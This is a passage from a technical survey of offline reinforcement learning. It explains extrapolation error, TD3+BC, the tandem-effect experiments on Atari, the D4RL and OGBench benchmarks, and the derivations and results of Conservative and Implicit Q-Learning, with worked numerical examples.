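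where a is the recorded action. The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises the squared distance from what the behaviour policy did. The size of Q depends on how a task happens to measure reward, so they set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value. Their only other change was to rescale each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

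The penalty depends on how often each action appears in the records, and it is larger for an action far from most of them. If the ordinary action is −1 and the good one is +1, choosing +1 gives an average penalty of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, and choosing −1 gives 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Switching to the good action therefore raises the objective only if its advantage exceeds 3.6/2.5 = 1.44 times the average absolute Q-value. In the example the average is 1.45 and the advantage is 9, so the switch raises the objective. In a long task, one torque may change the total by only 1 per cent, and then the penalty would prevent the switch. A small adjustment is still possible, because moving 0.1 away from a recorded action adds only 0.01 to the penalty.

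Small adjustments can still bring a large improvement. Fujimoto and Gu report these scores for Hopper on D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

| Source of the Hopper data | Behavioural cloning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Partly trained policy | 30.0 | 99.5 |
| Everything recorded while training that policy | 19.7 | 31.4 |
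| Mixture of partly trained and expert | 89.6 | 112.2 |
| Expert | 111.5 | 112.2 |

On data from the partly trained policy, TD3+BC scored more than three times as high as imitation, and on expert data it did not collapse as DDPG had. On random data it gained almost nothing. Without the imitation term, it performed poorly except on some of the random datasets, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' findings.

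TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, less than a third of the time taken by the faster of two more complicated methods. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it a "de-facto standard baseline" and adds later design improvements to it to build a new method, ReBRAC. But Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline method they examined, including their own TD3+BC, produced policies whose results varied widely from one episode to the next. A policy with a good average could still fail badly in some episodes, and its average could change noticeably with a little more training.

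### Comparing predicted value with actual return

Researchers can detect extrapolation error by comparing what the critic predicts with what the policy earns. Fujimoto and colleagues sampled 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the simulator from each one under the current policy until the episode ended, and computed the discounted sum of rewards. The diagnostic is then

gap = average predicted Q(s, a) − average actual discounted return

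If the predicted return is 300 and the actual return is 120, the gap is 180. A positive gap means the prediction is too high, and a gap that grows during training suggests that errors are compounding through the targets.

Kumar and colleagues plotted this gap for BEAR and BCQ on medium data. BEAR's gap was better behaved than BCQ's, which became increasingly negative on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Constraints and weighted minimums can therefore make a learner's values too low.

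A small average gap between predicted and actual return doesn't prove that a policy is good. Overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others, and predictions can be accurate even when the return is poor. Researchers therefore need to measure the return as well as the gap.

The diagnostic requires running the learned policy in the environment, because the dataset contains only the behaviour policy's returns. This takes some computing time in Hopper, but with patients it would mean giving the treatments whose safety is in question.

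Tuning has the same difficulty, because the obvious way to choose BCQ's Φ, BEAR's distance limit or TD3+BC's constant of 2.5 is to run the resulting policies and compare them. Fujimoto and Gu found no mention of separate tuning and test datasets in the papers on two competing methods, so they assumed the developers had made their design choices with the test datasets in mind. Published scores may therefore overstate how well the same methods would perform for someone who can't test the policy.

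### Constraints since 2025

Recent work tries to loosen the constraints without allowing arbitrary actions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes InAC, a method that learns by weighted imitation and divides each recorded action's weight by its probability under the behaviour policy, to remove the effect of action frequencies. In the 5 per cent example, suppose the advantage of 9 makes the good action's weight about 20 times larger before this correction. Ordinary weighted imitation would then take the good action 51 per cent of the time, and the corrected version 95 per cent. The division needs a good estimate of the behaviour policy, because an error in a very small probability causes a large error in the weight. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a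 penalty that applies only to actions outside the support.

Another approach avoids modelling the behaviour policy. Methods such as IQL use only recorded actions in their targets. They can't find the best action if it lies between two groups of recorded ones, as *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) illustrates. Mao and colleagues therefore allow any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. The distance is smaller around recorded actions that did well and larger around those that did badly, where there is more to gain from searching.

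They prove that these neighbourhoods approximate the support if there are enough records. Halving the distance multiplies the number of records their theorem requires by at least 2³ = 8 for Hopper's three torques, and by more than 130,000 (2¹⁷) for a simulated humanoid with 17. Their guarantee about the states the policy reaches also assumes that a small change in the action causes only a small change in what happens next. This assumption can fail when a robot is about to fall over.

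In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) return to BCQ's idea of sampling actions and selecting among them. They argue that using the critic to train the actor makes little sense offline, because a changed actor collects no data to correct the critic. To measure how far this training moves an actor away from the data, they counted how often it chose actions outside a region that contains about 95 per cent of a cloned policy's actions. The rate was 6.8 per cent for the cloned actor, 16.8 per cent for an actor trained with an imitation penalty, and 31.3 per cent for one trained by weighted imitation.

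Their alternative trains the actor only to imitate the data, freezes it, and uses the critic to choose among N of its sampled actions when the robot acts. On 30 simulated tasks, including mazes, object handling and puzzles, this raised the average success rate with an IQL critic from 47.89 to 68.49 per cent. Even a critic trained by plain Q-learning worked well. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues work on the older design, changing only the term that ties the policy to the data and not the value estimates.

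### Good actions that sampling misses

N has the same effect as n in BCQ. *VGAS* (2026) credits an earlier method, EMaQ, with showing that increasing the number of samples moves a learner from evaluating the behaviour policy towards full maximisation. Lin and colleagues warn that a larger N also makes it more likely that the learner picks an action whose value the critic overestimates. But a small N can leave out the best action.

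*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) gives (1 − μ)ᵀ as the probability that T draws all miss a target group of actions, where μ is the probability that the behaviour policy chooses from that group on each draw. A 95 per cent chance of drawing from the group at least once requires 59 draws if μ is 5 per cent and about 3,000 if μ is 0.1 per cent.

Good combinations of torques become rarer as the number of torques grows, even if a good value for each one is common. Suppose each torque has to fall in a range that the behaviour policy hits 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A sample then gets all three of Hopper's torques right 0.8 per cent of the time, and all 17 of the humanoid's about once in 760 billion draws. Kumar and colleagues met this problem when they tried BEAR with sampling alone, without training its actor to seek high values, and got worse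 solutions in some experiments.

Adding random candidates can help if the learner can test them. Khan, Nahim and Ju (2026), in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, combine samples from a pretrained policy with uniformly random actions. The chance of missing an action a is then

(1 − π_ref(a))^N₁ × (1 − 1/K)^N₂

where π_ref(a) is its probability under the pretrained policy, K is the number of possible actions, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pretrained and random samples. With 100 possible actions and ten samples of each kind, the chance of missing a 5 per cent action falls from 60 to 54 per cent. For an action the pretrained policy never takes, the first factor is 1 and only the random samples can find it.

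Experiments with the method used simple video games with 1,296 possible sequences of four moves. In the game Freeway, mixing random candidates with candidates from the pretrained policy scored 38.1, and the pretrained policy's candidates alone scored 37.2, so the random samples added little. Using only random candidates, and no longer weighting them by the pretrained policy, reduced the score to 11.1. This agent kept playing as it learned, so it could discover when it had overrated a random candidate. An offline learner that added random candidates would have to rely on the critic's values for actions outside the data, and DDPG failed on Hopper because it relied on such values.

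Drawing more samples from a model doesn't help if the model gives an action zero probability. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that this can happen even when the demonstrator sometimes takes the action. Its example has one common action and two rare ones, one of which is the best. If the demonstrator takes each rare action 0.2 per cent of the time, there is an 82 per cent chance that 50 records contain neither. In that case, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies never proposes either one, and the records don't show which of the two is better.

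## Two game-playing agents trained on identical data

In the concurrent Hopper experiment, an agent that never acted did much worse than the agent that collected the data, although both trained on the same transitions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a series of controlled tests on Atari video games to find out how much of the failure comes from bootstrapping, the data and the neural network.

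Their design is adapted from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same moving scene but only one controlled the movement. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

### One agent plays and both learn

The *active* agent plays the game and stores its latest million transitions in a replay buffer. The *passive* agent has the same network architecture but different random starting weights. At every update, both agents train on the same batch from the buffer. The passive agent plays only in test sessions, which add nothing to its training data. Both agents use Double DQN, a neural-network version of Double Q-learning.

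Ostrovski and colleagues trained the agents on 57 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. Each run lasted 200 million steps, and they tested both agents after every million. For most follow-up experiments they used two easy games, Pong and Breakout, and two harder ones, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from successfully. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the "tandem effect", and they also found it in small control tasks and with a different game-playing agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy policies disagreed in more than 75 per cent of recorded states, averaged over the 57 games. The passive agent also scored much lower in most games. Disagreement alone does not imply lower scores, because many moves in a game like Pong have no lasting consequences.

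The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions were less closely related. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued. Runaway values like those on Hopper therefore can't explain the failures in the other games.

The active agent rarely takes an action it does not prefer. It follows an *ε-greedy* policy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. If ε is 0.01 and a game has six actions, each non-preferred action appears about once in 600 visits to a state. But every action has a positive probability in every state the agent visits, so all are inside the support. The passive agent has difficulty because it has too few records of some actions, even though none is ruled out.

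### Giving both agents the same targets

Double DQN computes its target in two steps. One network chooses the best-looking next action, and a delayed copy of that network supplies its value:

r + γ Q̄(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest Q-value, and Q̄ is the delayed copy. If the passive agent fails because it bootstraps from its own bad estimates, then using the active agent's estimates should prevent the failure. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced each part of the target separately, then both together.

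| Who chooses the next action | Who values it | Passive agent's values, compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Higher |
| Passive | Active | About the same |
| Active | Passive | Lower |
| Active | Active | About the same |

Using the active agent's values removed the overestimation, but the passive agent still played much worse than the active one in all four versions. In the last version, both networks received exactly the same sequence of targets, but the passive agent failed in all but the easiest games.

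This is possible because each target applies only to the recorded action. Suppose that in some Breakout position the active agent moves left, and the target for moving left is 10. Both networks learn that value. For moving right, the active network outputs 8 and the passive network outputs 12, while the true value is 2. The active agent keeps moving left, so the buffer gains almost no evidence that 12 is too high. In its next test session, the passive agent moves right and misses the ball. If the active network had made the same error, the active agent would have tried moving right and corrected it.

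### More random actions and more data

If the problem is too few records of non-preferred actions, adding more should help. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent reached a larger fraction of the active agent's score when they raised ε and a smaller fraction when they lowered it. This fraction is hard to interpret on its own because a high ε also makes the active agent worse at games that require precision. But random actions also helped in a later test on data from a frozen network, whose skill did not depend on how ε affected training.

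Randomness in the game had no substantial effect. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. This makes outcomes less predictable but does not lead the agent to choose actions it would otherwise avoid.

A larger replay buffer helped the passive agent somewhat, but mostly delayed its failure. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why agents in earlier work learned successfully from full Atari training histories while the passive agent did not. Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse, so too little training did not cause the failure.

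### What the network does with rare actions

Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether the network itself was the source of the bad values. In one test, they trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's outputs for every action in each recorded state, whereas shared targets had given it a value for only one action per record. The gap shrank greatly, and it disappeared in some games but not all. The passive network could therefore represent a good policy, and had mostly lacked information about the actions the active agent did not take.

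They also varied the size of both networks on small control tasks such as balancing a pole. The gap between active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. They suggest that a wider network has less need to give different state-action pairs the same value, while a deeper one may favour simpler solutions that generalise too far. This evidence is weaker than the Atari tests because the tasks are small, the explanation for depth is speculative, and an appendix describes both trends in reverse while saying they agree with the main text.

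The result was clearer when the passive agent used the first few layers of the active agent's five-layer Atari network and trained only the rest. The passive agent played better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final layer, which is a linear function of the features below it. The active agent had learned those features while acting, so the passive agent was less able to treat a rare action like a common one.

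The learning algorithm also affects how well the passive agent performs. When the passive agent used QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average, it matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout. In the other two games, it was worse or less stable than the ordinary passive agent.

### How a skilled agent lost its skill

Two networks with different starting weights might drift apart because small initial differences grow. The *forked tandem* experiment removes those differences by copying an agent partway through normal training. The researchers then freeze the original's weights but let it continue to play, and the copy trains only on the original's new data.

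The copy began as a skilled player and received unlimited data from its own starting policy, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the researchers froze the replay buffer instead of the policy, performance also collapsed, though more slowly. The frozen buffer contained only a million transitions, but they came from many versions of an agent that was still learning, so they included a wider range of actions than a single policy's data.

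The maximum in Q-learning's target might still have been the cause, because it tends to select overestimated values. The researchers therefore replaced Q-learning with SARSA, whose target uses the action the frozen policy took next. They then removed bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action. This is *Monte Carlo regression*, an ordinary prediction task with fixed targets.

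An agent that picks the highest-valued action can't do worse than the frozen policy if its values are accurate for every action. But under both methods, performance collapsed as badly as before. Monte Carlo regression predicted returns accurately on the recorded data, but the policy based on those predictions still failed. A copy that started from new random weights also learned to predict returns well, but it never played better than chance.

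A network can predict values accurately on average and still make an error that ruins the policy. Suppose the usual action in some state is worth 10, and another action is worth 2 but appears in one record out of 600. If the network values the rare action at 11, the error of 9 adds only 9/600 = 0.015 to the average error on the data. The agent will still choose the rare action whenever it reaches that state. That action may lead to states the frozen policy seldom visits, where the network's values are even less reliable.

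The copy kept much more of its skill when the researchers froze every layer except the final linear one. Freezing fewer layers did little to prevent the collapse.

### Letting the passive agent play

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much experience of its own the passive agent needs by letting both agents play and giving each a separate buffer. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent.

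*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on 55 Atari games. One agent played 90 per cent of the episodes and the other played 10 per cent, and both trained on the same batches from a single buffer. The agent that played 10 per cent still did much worse. The gap narrowed as its share increased, and the same pattern appeared on simulated robots.

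Lin and colleagues also trained groups of ten agents that shared all their data, so each agent produced about 10 per cent of its own training data. These agents did better than the 10 per cent player in the two-agent experiment. The researchers think it probably helped that the remaining data came from nine agents instead of one, which gave a wider range of experience. But most group members still did worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data.

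This disadvantage remained even when each agent's own transitions were sampled often enough to make up at least half of its training data. Ostrovski and colleagues' 50 per cent result came from an agent that filled an entire buffer by playing. In the group of ten, oversampling only repeated the same small share of experience. The amount of new experience may therefore matter more than its weight in training, and an offline learner can't collect new experience.

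### Whether bootstrapping is the cause

Two years before the tandem study, Kumar and colleagues made bootstrapping central to their explanation of offline failure. Their analysis, like Fujimoto and colleagues' recursion, adds a new error at each step to the error carried back from later states. Training never directly reduces the new error for actions outside the data.

An experiment in a small grid showed this. The goal was in one corner, but the behaviour policy usually went to another. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the rarely visited part of the grid into the part with plenty of data. Estimating only the behaviour policy's value spread less error, but that policy was poor at reaching the goal.

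BEAR's success on simulated robots doesn't reveal which part of the process caused the failure, because BEAR restricts both the actions used in the targets and the actions the robot takes. The tandem experiments separate the two. The passive agent did not play well even with correct-looking targets, and it still failed when trained without bootstrapping. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. They attributed the failure mainly to a network that extrapolates badly from data with too few records of some actions.

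The evidence for this conclusion is strong for Atari agents with ε-greedy data, although the swapped-target test covered only four games. It is less clear how far it applies to robots like Hopper. An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions, and its data contain a few examples of each. A robot's actor can search a continuous range of torques for the ones whose value the critic overestimates most, and Kumar and colleagues' HalfCheetah results suggest that bootstrapping can severely amplify such errors.

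The dispute matters for methods like the one from Gulcehre and colleagues, which uses the maximum only at deployment. The SARSA and Monte Carlo results show that using the maximum only at deployment can be enough to cause failure.

### Evidence since 2025

Bootstrapping can cause large errors even when the data includes every action. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a "combination lock", a line of states in which the correct action moves the agent one step forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Their data covered both actions in every state. They compared ordinary DQN with a version whose target adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal must pass through about 4,096 bootstrapped estimates in the ordinary version, but only 64 in the other.

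Ordinary DQN's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A larger network helped little or not at all. Longer targets also improved results substantially on many simulated robot tasks, with datasets of up to a billion transitions. Park and colleagues designed these datasets for broad coverage, so their results suggest that bootstrapping can make an agent fail on a long task even when its data cover the task well. This failure differs from the tandem effect, in which an agent can fail without bootstrapping because its data lack certain actions.

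Longer targets include the rewards that followed the behaviour policy's bad choices. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that each suboptimal action inside the target adds a systematic bias, so no fixed length is best for every update. Its method is meant to shorten the chain of estimates without adding this bias, and it outperformed both one-step and fixed-length targets on long robot tasks.

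Other work supports the emphasis on the network. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues trained agents to move boxes around a grid and tested them on combinations of moves they had not practised. Agents that bootstrapped did slightly better than agents trained on complete returns, but network size made a much greater difference. However, these agents collected their own data, so they could correct mistakes that a passive learner can't.

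A passive network does not always fail when it takes control. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) alternates two networks on simulated robot tasks. One acts while the other learns from its data. At regular intervals, the passive network takes over and the active one restarts from random weights. In the paper's four main tasks, performance did not drop at these handovers. The networks learned from a buffer that kept every transition since the start of training, and cutting its capacity from a million transitions to 400,000 noticeably reduced performance. Each passive network also started collecting its own data as soon as it took over, so it could correct any early mistakes.

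Maheshwari and colleagues were trying to keep networks able to learn, not to test the tandem effect. Their method also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer and learns only from recent data, so a long history can't explain that result. PPO makes recorded actions more or less likely according to how well they turned out, and its critic estimates the values of states instead of actions. It may avoid the tandem effect because it never chooses an action by comparing the estimated values of actions it has rarely seen. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the tandem design to agents that use a learned simulator to choose actions.

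## Benchmark datasets and methods that distrust unseen actions

Early researchers in offline learning mostly tested their methods on data from their own training runs, which made the results hard to compare. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shared collection of datasets for robot control, mazes, driving and traffic. Each dataset comes with a simulator, so researchers can train a policy on the fixed data and then measure the reward it obtains.

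Fu and colleagues preferred simulators to real-world logs because nobody can reliably score a new policy from a log alone. They cite a 2017 advertising contest in which policies were scored this way on an unusually large dataset. The estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

### Five records of the same robot

For each of three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, researchers use several D4RL datasets that differ mainly in behaviour policy.

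| Dataset | Behaviour policy | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A network with random starting weights | Sustained hopping or running |
| Medium | One policy whose training stopped early | Movement much better than that policy's |
| Medium-replay | Every version of the policy up to the medium level | Skilled movement, though there are many kinds of mistake |
| Medium-expert | The medium policy for half the data and an expert for the other half | Actions that neither policy takes |
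| Expert | A fully trained policy | Mistakes, and so evidence of what does harm |

Most of these datasets have a million transitions. Medium-expert has two million, and medium-replay has about 200,000 for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the other robots. As before, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

In the first tests on D4RL, offline methods did best on data from a single trained policy and worse on mixtures of data from different policies. Except on Hopper, they scored about the same on medium-expert data as on medium data, even though an expert policy generated half of the medium-expert data.

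### Why the mazes require joining paths

In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk through a maze to a goal. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that. To collect the data, a planner picked a series of waypoints and a trained controller walked the robot from one to the next. In the "diverse" datasets, both the start and the destination were random. In the "play" datasets, they came from a hand-picked list, and the destination was not necessarily the goal used in the test.

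The records may therefore include trips from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C. A learner can still reach C from A by joining the two trips at B, which researchers call *stitching*. Copying whole trips doesn't produce this route, and copying the usual action at B may take the robot wherever most recorded trips were going.

Bootstrapping can join the trips only if the learner values B by the best recorded way of continuing from there. *One-step* methods instead learn the value of the behaviour policy and improve the policy once. Suppose the route to the goal has ten junctions, the recorded trips take the correct turn at each one half of the time, and a wrong turn never leads to the goal. After a correct first turn, the behaviour policy reaches the goal once in 512 attempts on average, so the correct turn is worth about 0.002 and the wrong turn 0. A small error in the network can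 reverse that difference. If the learner assumes the best recorded turn at every later junction, the correct first turn is worth 1, before discounting.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, demonstrated this with data from one optimal trip and 99 trips of random moves in a small U-shaped maze. The one-step method's values fell to nearly zero away from the goal, and its policy was poor. A method that repeated the improvement at every step recovered values close to the true ones.

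Ordinary Q-learning repeats the improvement by taking the maximum over estimated action values, which also selects overrated actions. The two best-known methods from this period keep the repeated improvement but deal with unseen actions in different ways.

### Deriving Conservative Q-Learning

BCQ and the other policy constraints limit which actions the learned policy may choose. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which instead changes the values by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty takes three steps to build.

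1. At each recorded state, choose a distribution μ over actions and penalise the average Q-value under μ. This lowers the values of unseen actions, but it also lowers those of recorded ones.
2. Subtract the average Q-value of the recorded actions, so that training raises them again.
3. Let μ concentrate on the actions that currently have the highest values, because overestimates are most likely to be there. A bonus for spreading probability (the entropy of μ) stops it from putting everything on one action. The best μ is then the *softmax* distribution, which gives each action a weight proportional to e^Q.

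Substituting that μ into the penalty gives, for a state s,

α · [ log Σ e^Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions ]

where the sum runs over all possible actions and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. The complete loss adds half the squared difference between each recorded Q-value and its usual target.

The gradient of the penalty with respect to one Q-value is

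α · [ softmax weight of a − share of a in the data ]

Suppose a state has two actions, a recorded one with an estimated value of 2 and an unrecorded one with an estimated value of 5. The softmax weight of the unrecorded action is e⁵/(e² + e⁵) = 148.4/155.8 = 0.953, and its share of the data is 0, so its gradient is 0.953α. The recorded action has a weight of 0.047 and a share of 1, so its gradient is −0.953α. Training moves each value against its gradient. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, the unrecorded value falls from 5 to 4.05 and the recorded value rises from 2 to 2.95. A second step takes them to 3.30 and 3.70, so the recorded action ranks first.

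The squared-error term then pulls the recorded action's value back towards its target, but nothing raises the unrecorded action's value again, because no record provides a target for it.

These are the values of slow and fast in the two-world example, so CQL would choose slow there. Slow is the right choice in world B, where fast gives a reward of −10, but choosing it loses 7.2 in world A, where fast gives 10. The penalty lets the learner treat an unknown action consistently but adds no information about it.

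### What the lower bound covers

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that CQL's values can be lower bounds on the true values. Which values the bound covers depends on the form of the penalty.

With only the first step of the derivation, the bound covers every action at every recorded state. Adding the second step makes the estimates less pessimistic but weakens the guarantee. If μ equals the policy, the bound then covers only the policy's average value at each recorded state:

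Σ π(a|s) Q̂(s, a) ≤ V^π(s)

where Q̂ is the estimate, π is the policy and V^π(s) is what the policy would really earn from s. The estimate for a single action may still be too high, particularly for an action the behaviour policy often takes. For the softmax version, which most of the experiments use, the proof also requires the policy to change slowly between updates.

The proofs hold with high probability if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error and every possible action appears at least once at every recorded state. They therefore don't cover an action with no records, such as fast, although the gradient still lowers its value. Kumar and colleagues extend the proofs from tables to linear models and a simplified theory of neural networks, but leave ordinary deep networks to future work.

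A lower bound can also be far too low. Before the effects of later steps, the penalty with μ equal to the policy reduces a policy's value at a state by

α · Σ π(a) · [ π(a)/β(a) − 1 ]

where β(a) is the share of action a in the data. Copying the behaviour policy costs nothing. Always taking an action that makes up 5 per cent of the data costs (1/0.05 − 1)α = 19α, whether the action is good or bad.

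### Implicit Q-Learning step by step

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues tested in the U-shaped maze, avoids evaluating unseen actions. It trains three networks, one each for Q(s, a), the state value V(s), and the policy.

**Fitting V with an expectile.** An average is the number m that minimises the squared distance to a set of values. An *expectile* does the same with unequal weights. Values above m count with weight τ, and values below it with weight 1 − τ. IQL fits V(s) to the τ-expectile of the Q-values of recorded actions, by minimising

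|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest recorded value. Return to the state where a good action worth 10 makes up 5 per cent of the records and an ordinary action worth 1 makes up the rest. V is 1.45 at τ = 0.5, 3.89 at τ = 0.9 and 8.55 at τ = 0.99.

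**Updating Q.** IQL fits Q with an ordinary average to the target r + γV(s′) for each recorded transition. This target contains no maximum and no action at s′, so no guess about an unseen action can enter it. Fitting Q separately from V matters when outcomes are random. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 10. The 0.9-expectile of those rewards is 50, so using it would overvalue the action because of occasional luck. IQL avoids this by averaging over outcomes first and then taking the expectile over actions.

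**Extracting a policy.** The policy network learns to imitate recorded actions, each weighted by e^(β(Q − V)), where β is now a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. At β = 0.5 in the example above, the good action's weight is e^(0.5 × 9) ≈ 90 times that of the ordinary one, and the policy takes the good action 83 per cent of the time. At β = 0 the policy takes it 5 per cent of the time, as in the data.

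Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value available from actions inside the support. The proof assumes exact values, and training gets harder as τ rises. In Hopper almost every recorded state has only one recorded action, so the network must compare actions across similar states. One overrated record can then have a large effect at high τ. In the two-world example, IQL would value go at 1.8 and choose slow, as CQL does.

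### Networks that agree and are still wrong

A third approach trains several Q-networks from different starting weights and treats large differences between their estimates as a sign of missing data. An *ensemble penalty* uses the lowest estimate, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This works if the networks give similar values where there are many records and different values elsewhere.

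The networks can also share an error. They have the same design and train on the same records, so they can all extend an upward slope past the edge of the data. If they also train on shared targets, an error in a target affects every network. Suppose ten networks all overrate an action by 50, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 standard deviations below the average, so it is still about 42 too high. Subtracting two standard deviations from the average would leave an error of about 40.

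Kumar and colleagues measured the gap between predicted value and actual return on Hopper, where a positive number is an overestimate.

| Hopper data | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Twenty networks did far better than two but still gave values that no Hopper run could achieve. On medium data, the error was larger with ten networks than with four. Taking a minimum over up to 20 networks therefore does not control extrapolation error in these datasets. The test does not rule out success with larger ensembles, or with ensembles whose networks are deliberately trained to differ.

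CQL was the only method in the comparison whose values were too low on all three datasets, as its theory intends.

### The first results

The original CQL scores differ most from imitation's when the data contain both good and bad behaviour. On Hopper, CQL scored 10.8 and imitation 9.8 with random data, and 109.9 and 109.0 with expert data. With a mixture of the two, CQL scored 110.5 and imitation only 10.1, because the imitator copied the random actions too.

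A year later Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with these and other methods. The table averages their scores within each type of dataset.

| Data | Imitation | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 52 | 76 | 75 | 78 | 77 |
| U-shaped maze (2) | 50 | 63 | 75 | 79 | 75 |
| Medium maze (2) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 57 | 71 |
| Large maze (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 44 |

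The four offline methods score about the same on the locomotion data. Imitating only the best tenth of the recorded episodes scored 74 on that data, so selecting good episodes accounts for most of the gain over plain imitation. The data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal trips, and the one-step method failed completely on them. TD3+BC repeats its policy improvement step but also did badly on these mazes, so repetition alone isn't enough.

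Small differences in scores between papers from this period mean little. D4RL's maintainers revised the locomotion datasets, and imitation scored 29.0 on the old version of Hopper's medium data and 52.9 on the new one. Kostrikov and colleagues found that two earlier papers had compared their own scores on the new version with CQL's scores on the old one, which made CQL look worse than it was.

### D4RL and OGBench in 2026

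Scores on the locomotion tasks have since risen close to the top of the scale. In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) report average scores over 15 locomotion datasets of 81.7 for TD3+BC, 84.8 for IQL, 85.6 for CQL and 93.9 for ReBRAC, the improved version of TD3+BC. Their own method, DiffMPC, starts from a ReBRAC policy and adjusts it before every action using a learned simulator. It averages 98.5 but takes nearly 200 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for ReBRAC.

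The large mazes still leave room for improvement. ReBRAC scores 59 and 51 on the two datasets, and DiffMPC scores 67 and 66. The standard deviations across ten training runs are between 25 and 31 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A single run could also easily produce a policy that scores far below the average.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a successor to D4RL with eight types of environment and 85 datasets. Its learners receive a goal along with the state and must learn to reach many goals from the same data. The tasks test stitching, long sequences of actions, and control under random outcomes, which Fu and colleagues had named as a gap in D4RL. Researchers also use OGBench for ordinary reward-based learning by fixing one goal and relabelling the recorded transitions with rewards for reaching it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*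 (2026) runs all its experiments on OGBench, with a standard set of 50 of these single-goal tasks, half locomotion and half object handling.

*Minari* (2026) describes a public library that hosts 338 datasets, 31 of them from D4RL, along with the script that generated each one. A researcher can rerun a script with a different behaviour policy to test how much a method's score depends on that policy.

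### Whether value error is the main obstacle

CQL, IQL and ensemble penalties all rest on the assumption that offline learners fail mainly because their value estimates are wrong. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by separating three possible causes of failure: wrong value estimates, a policy that makes poor use of good estimates, and unfamiliar states that the policy meets once it acts.

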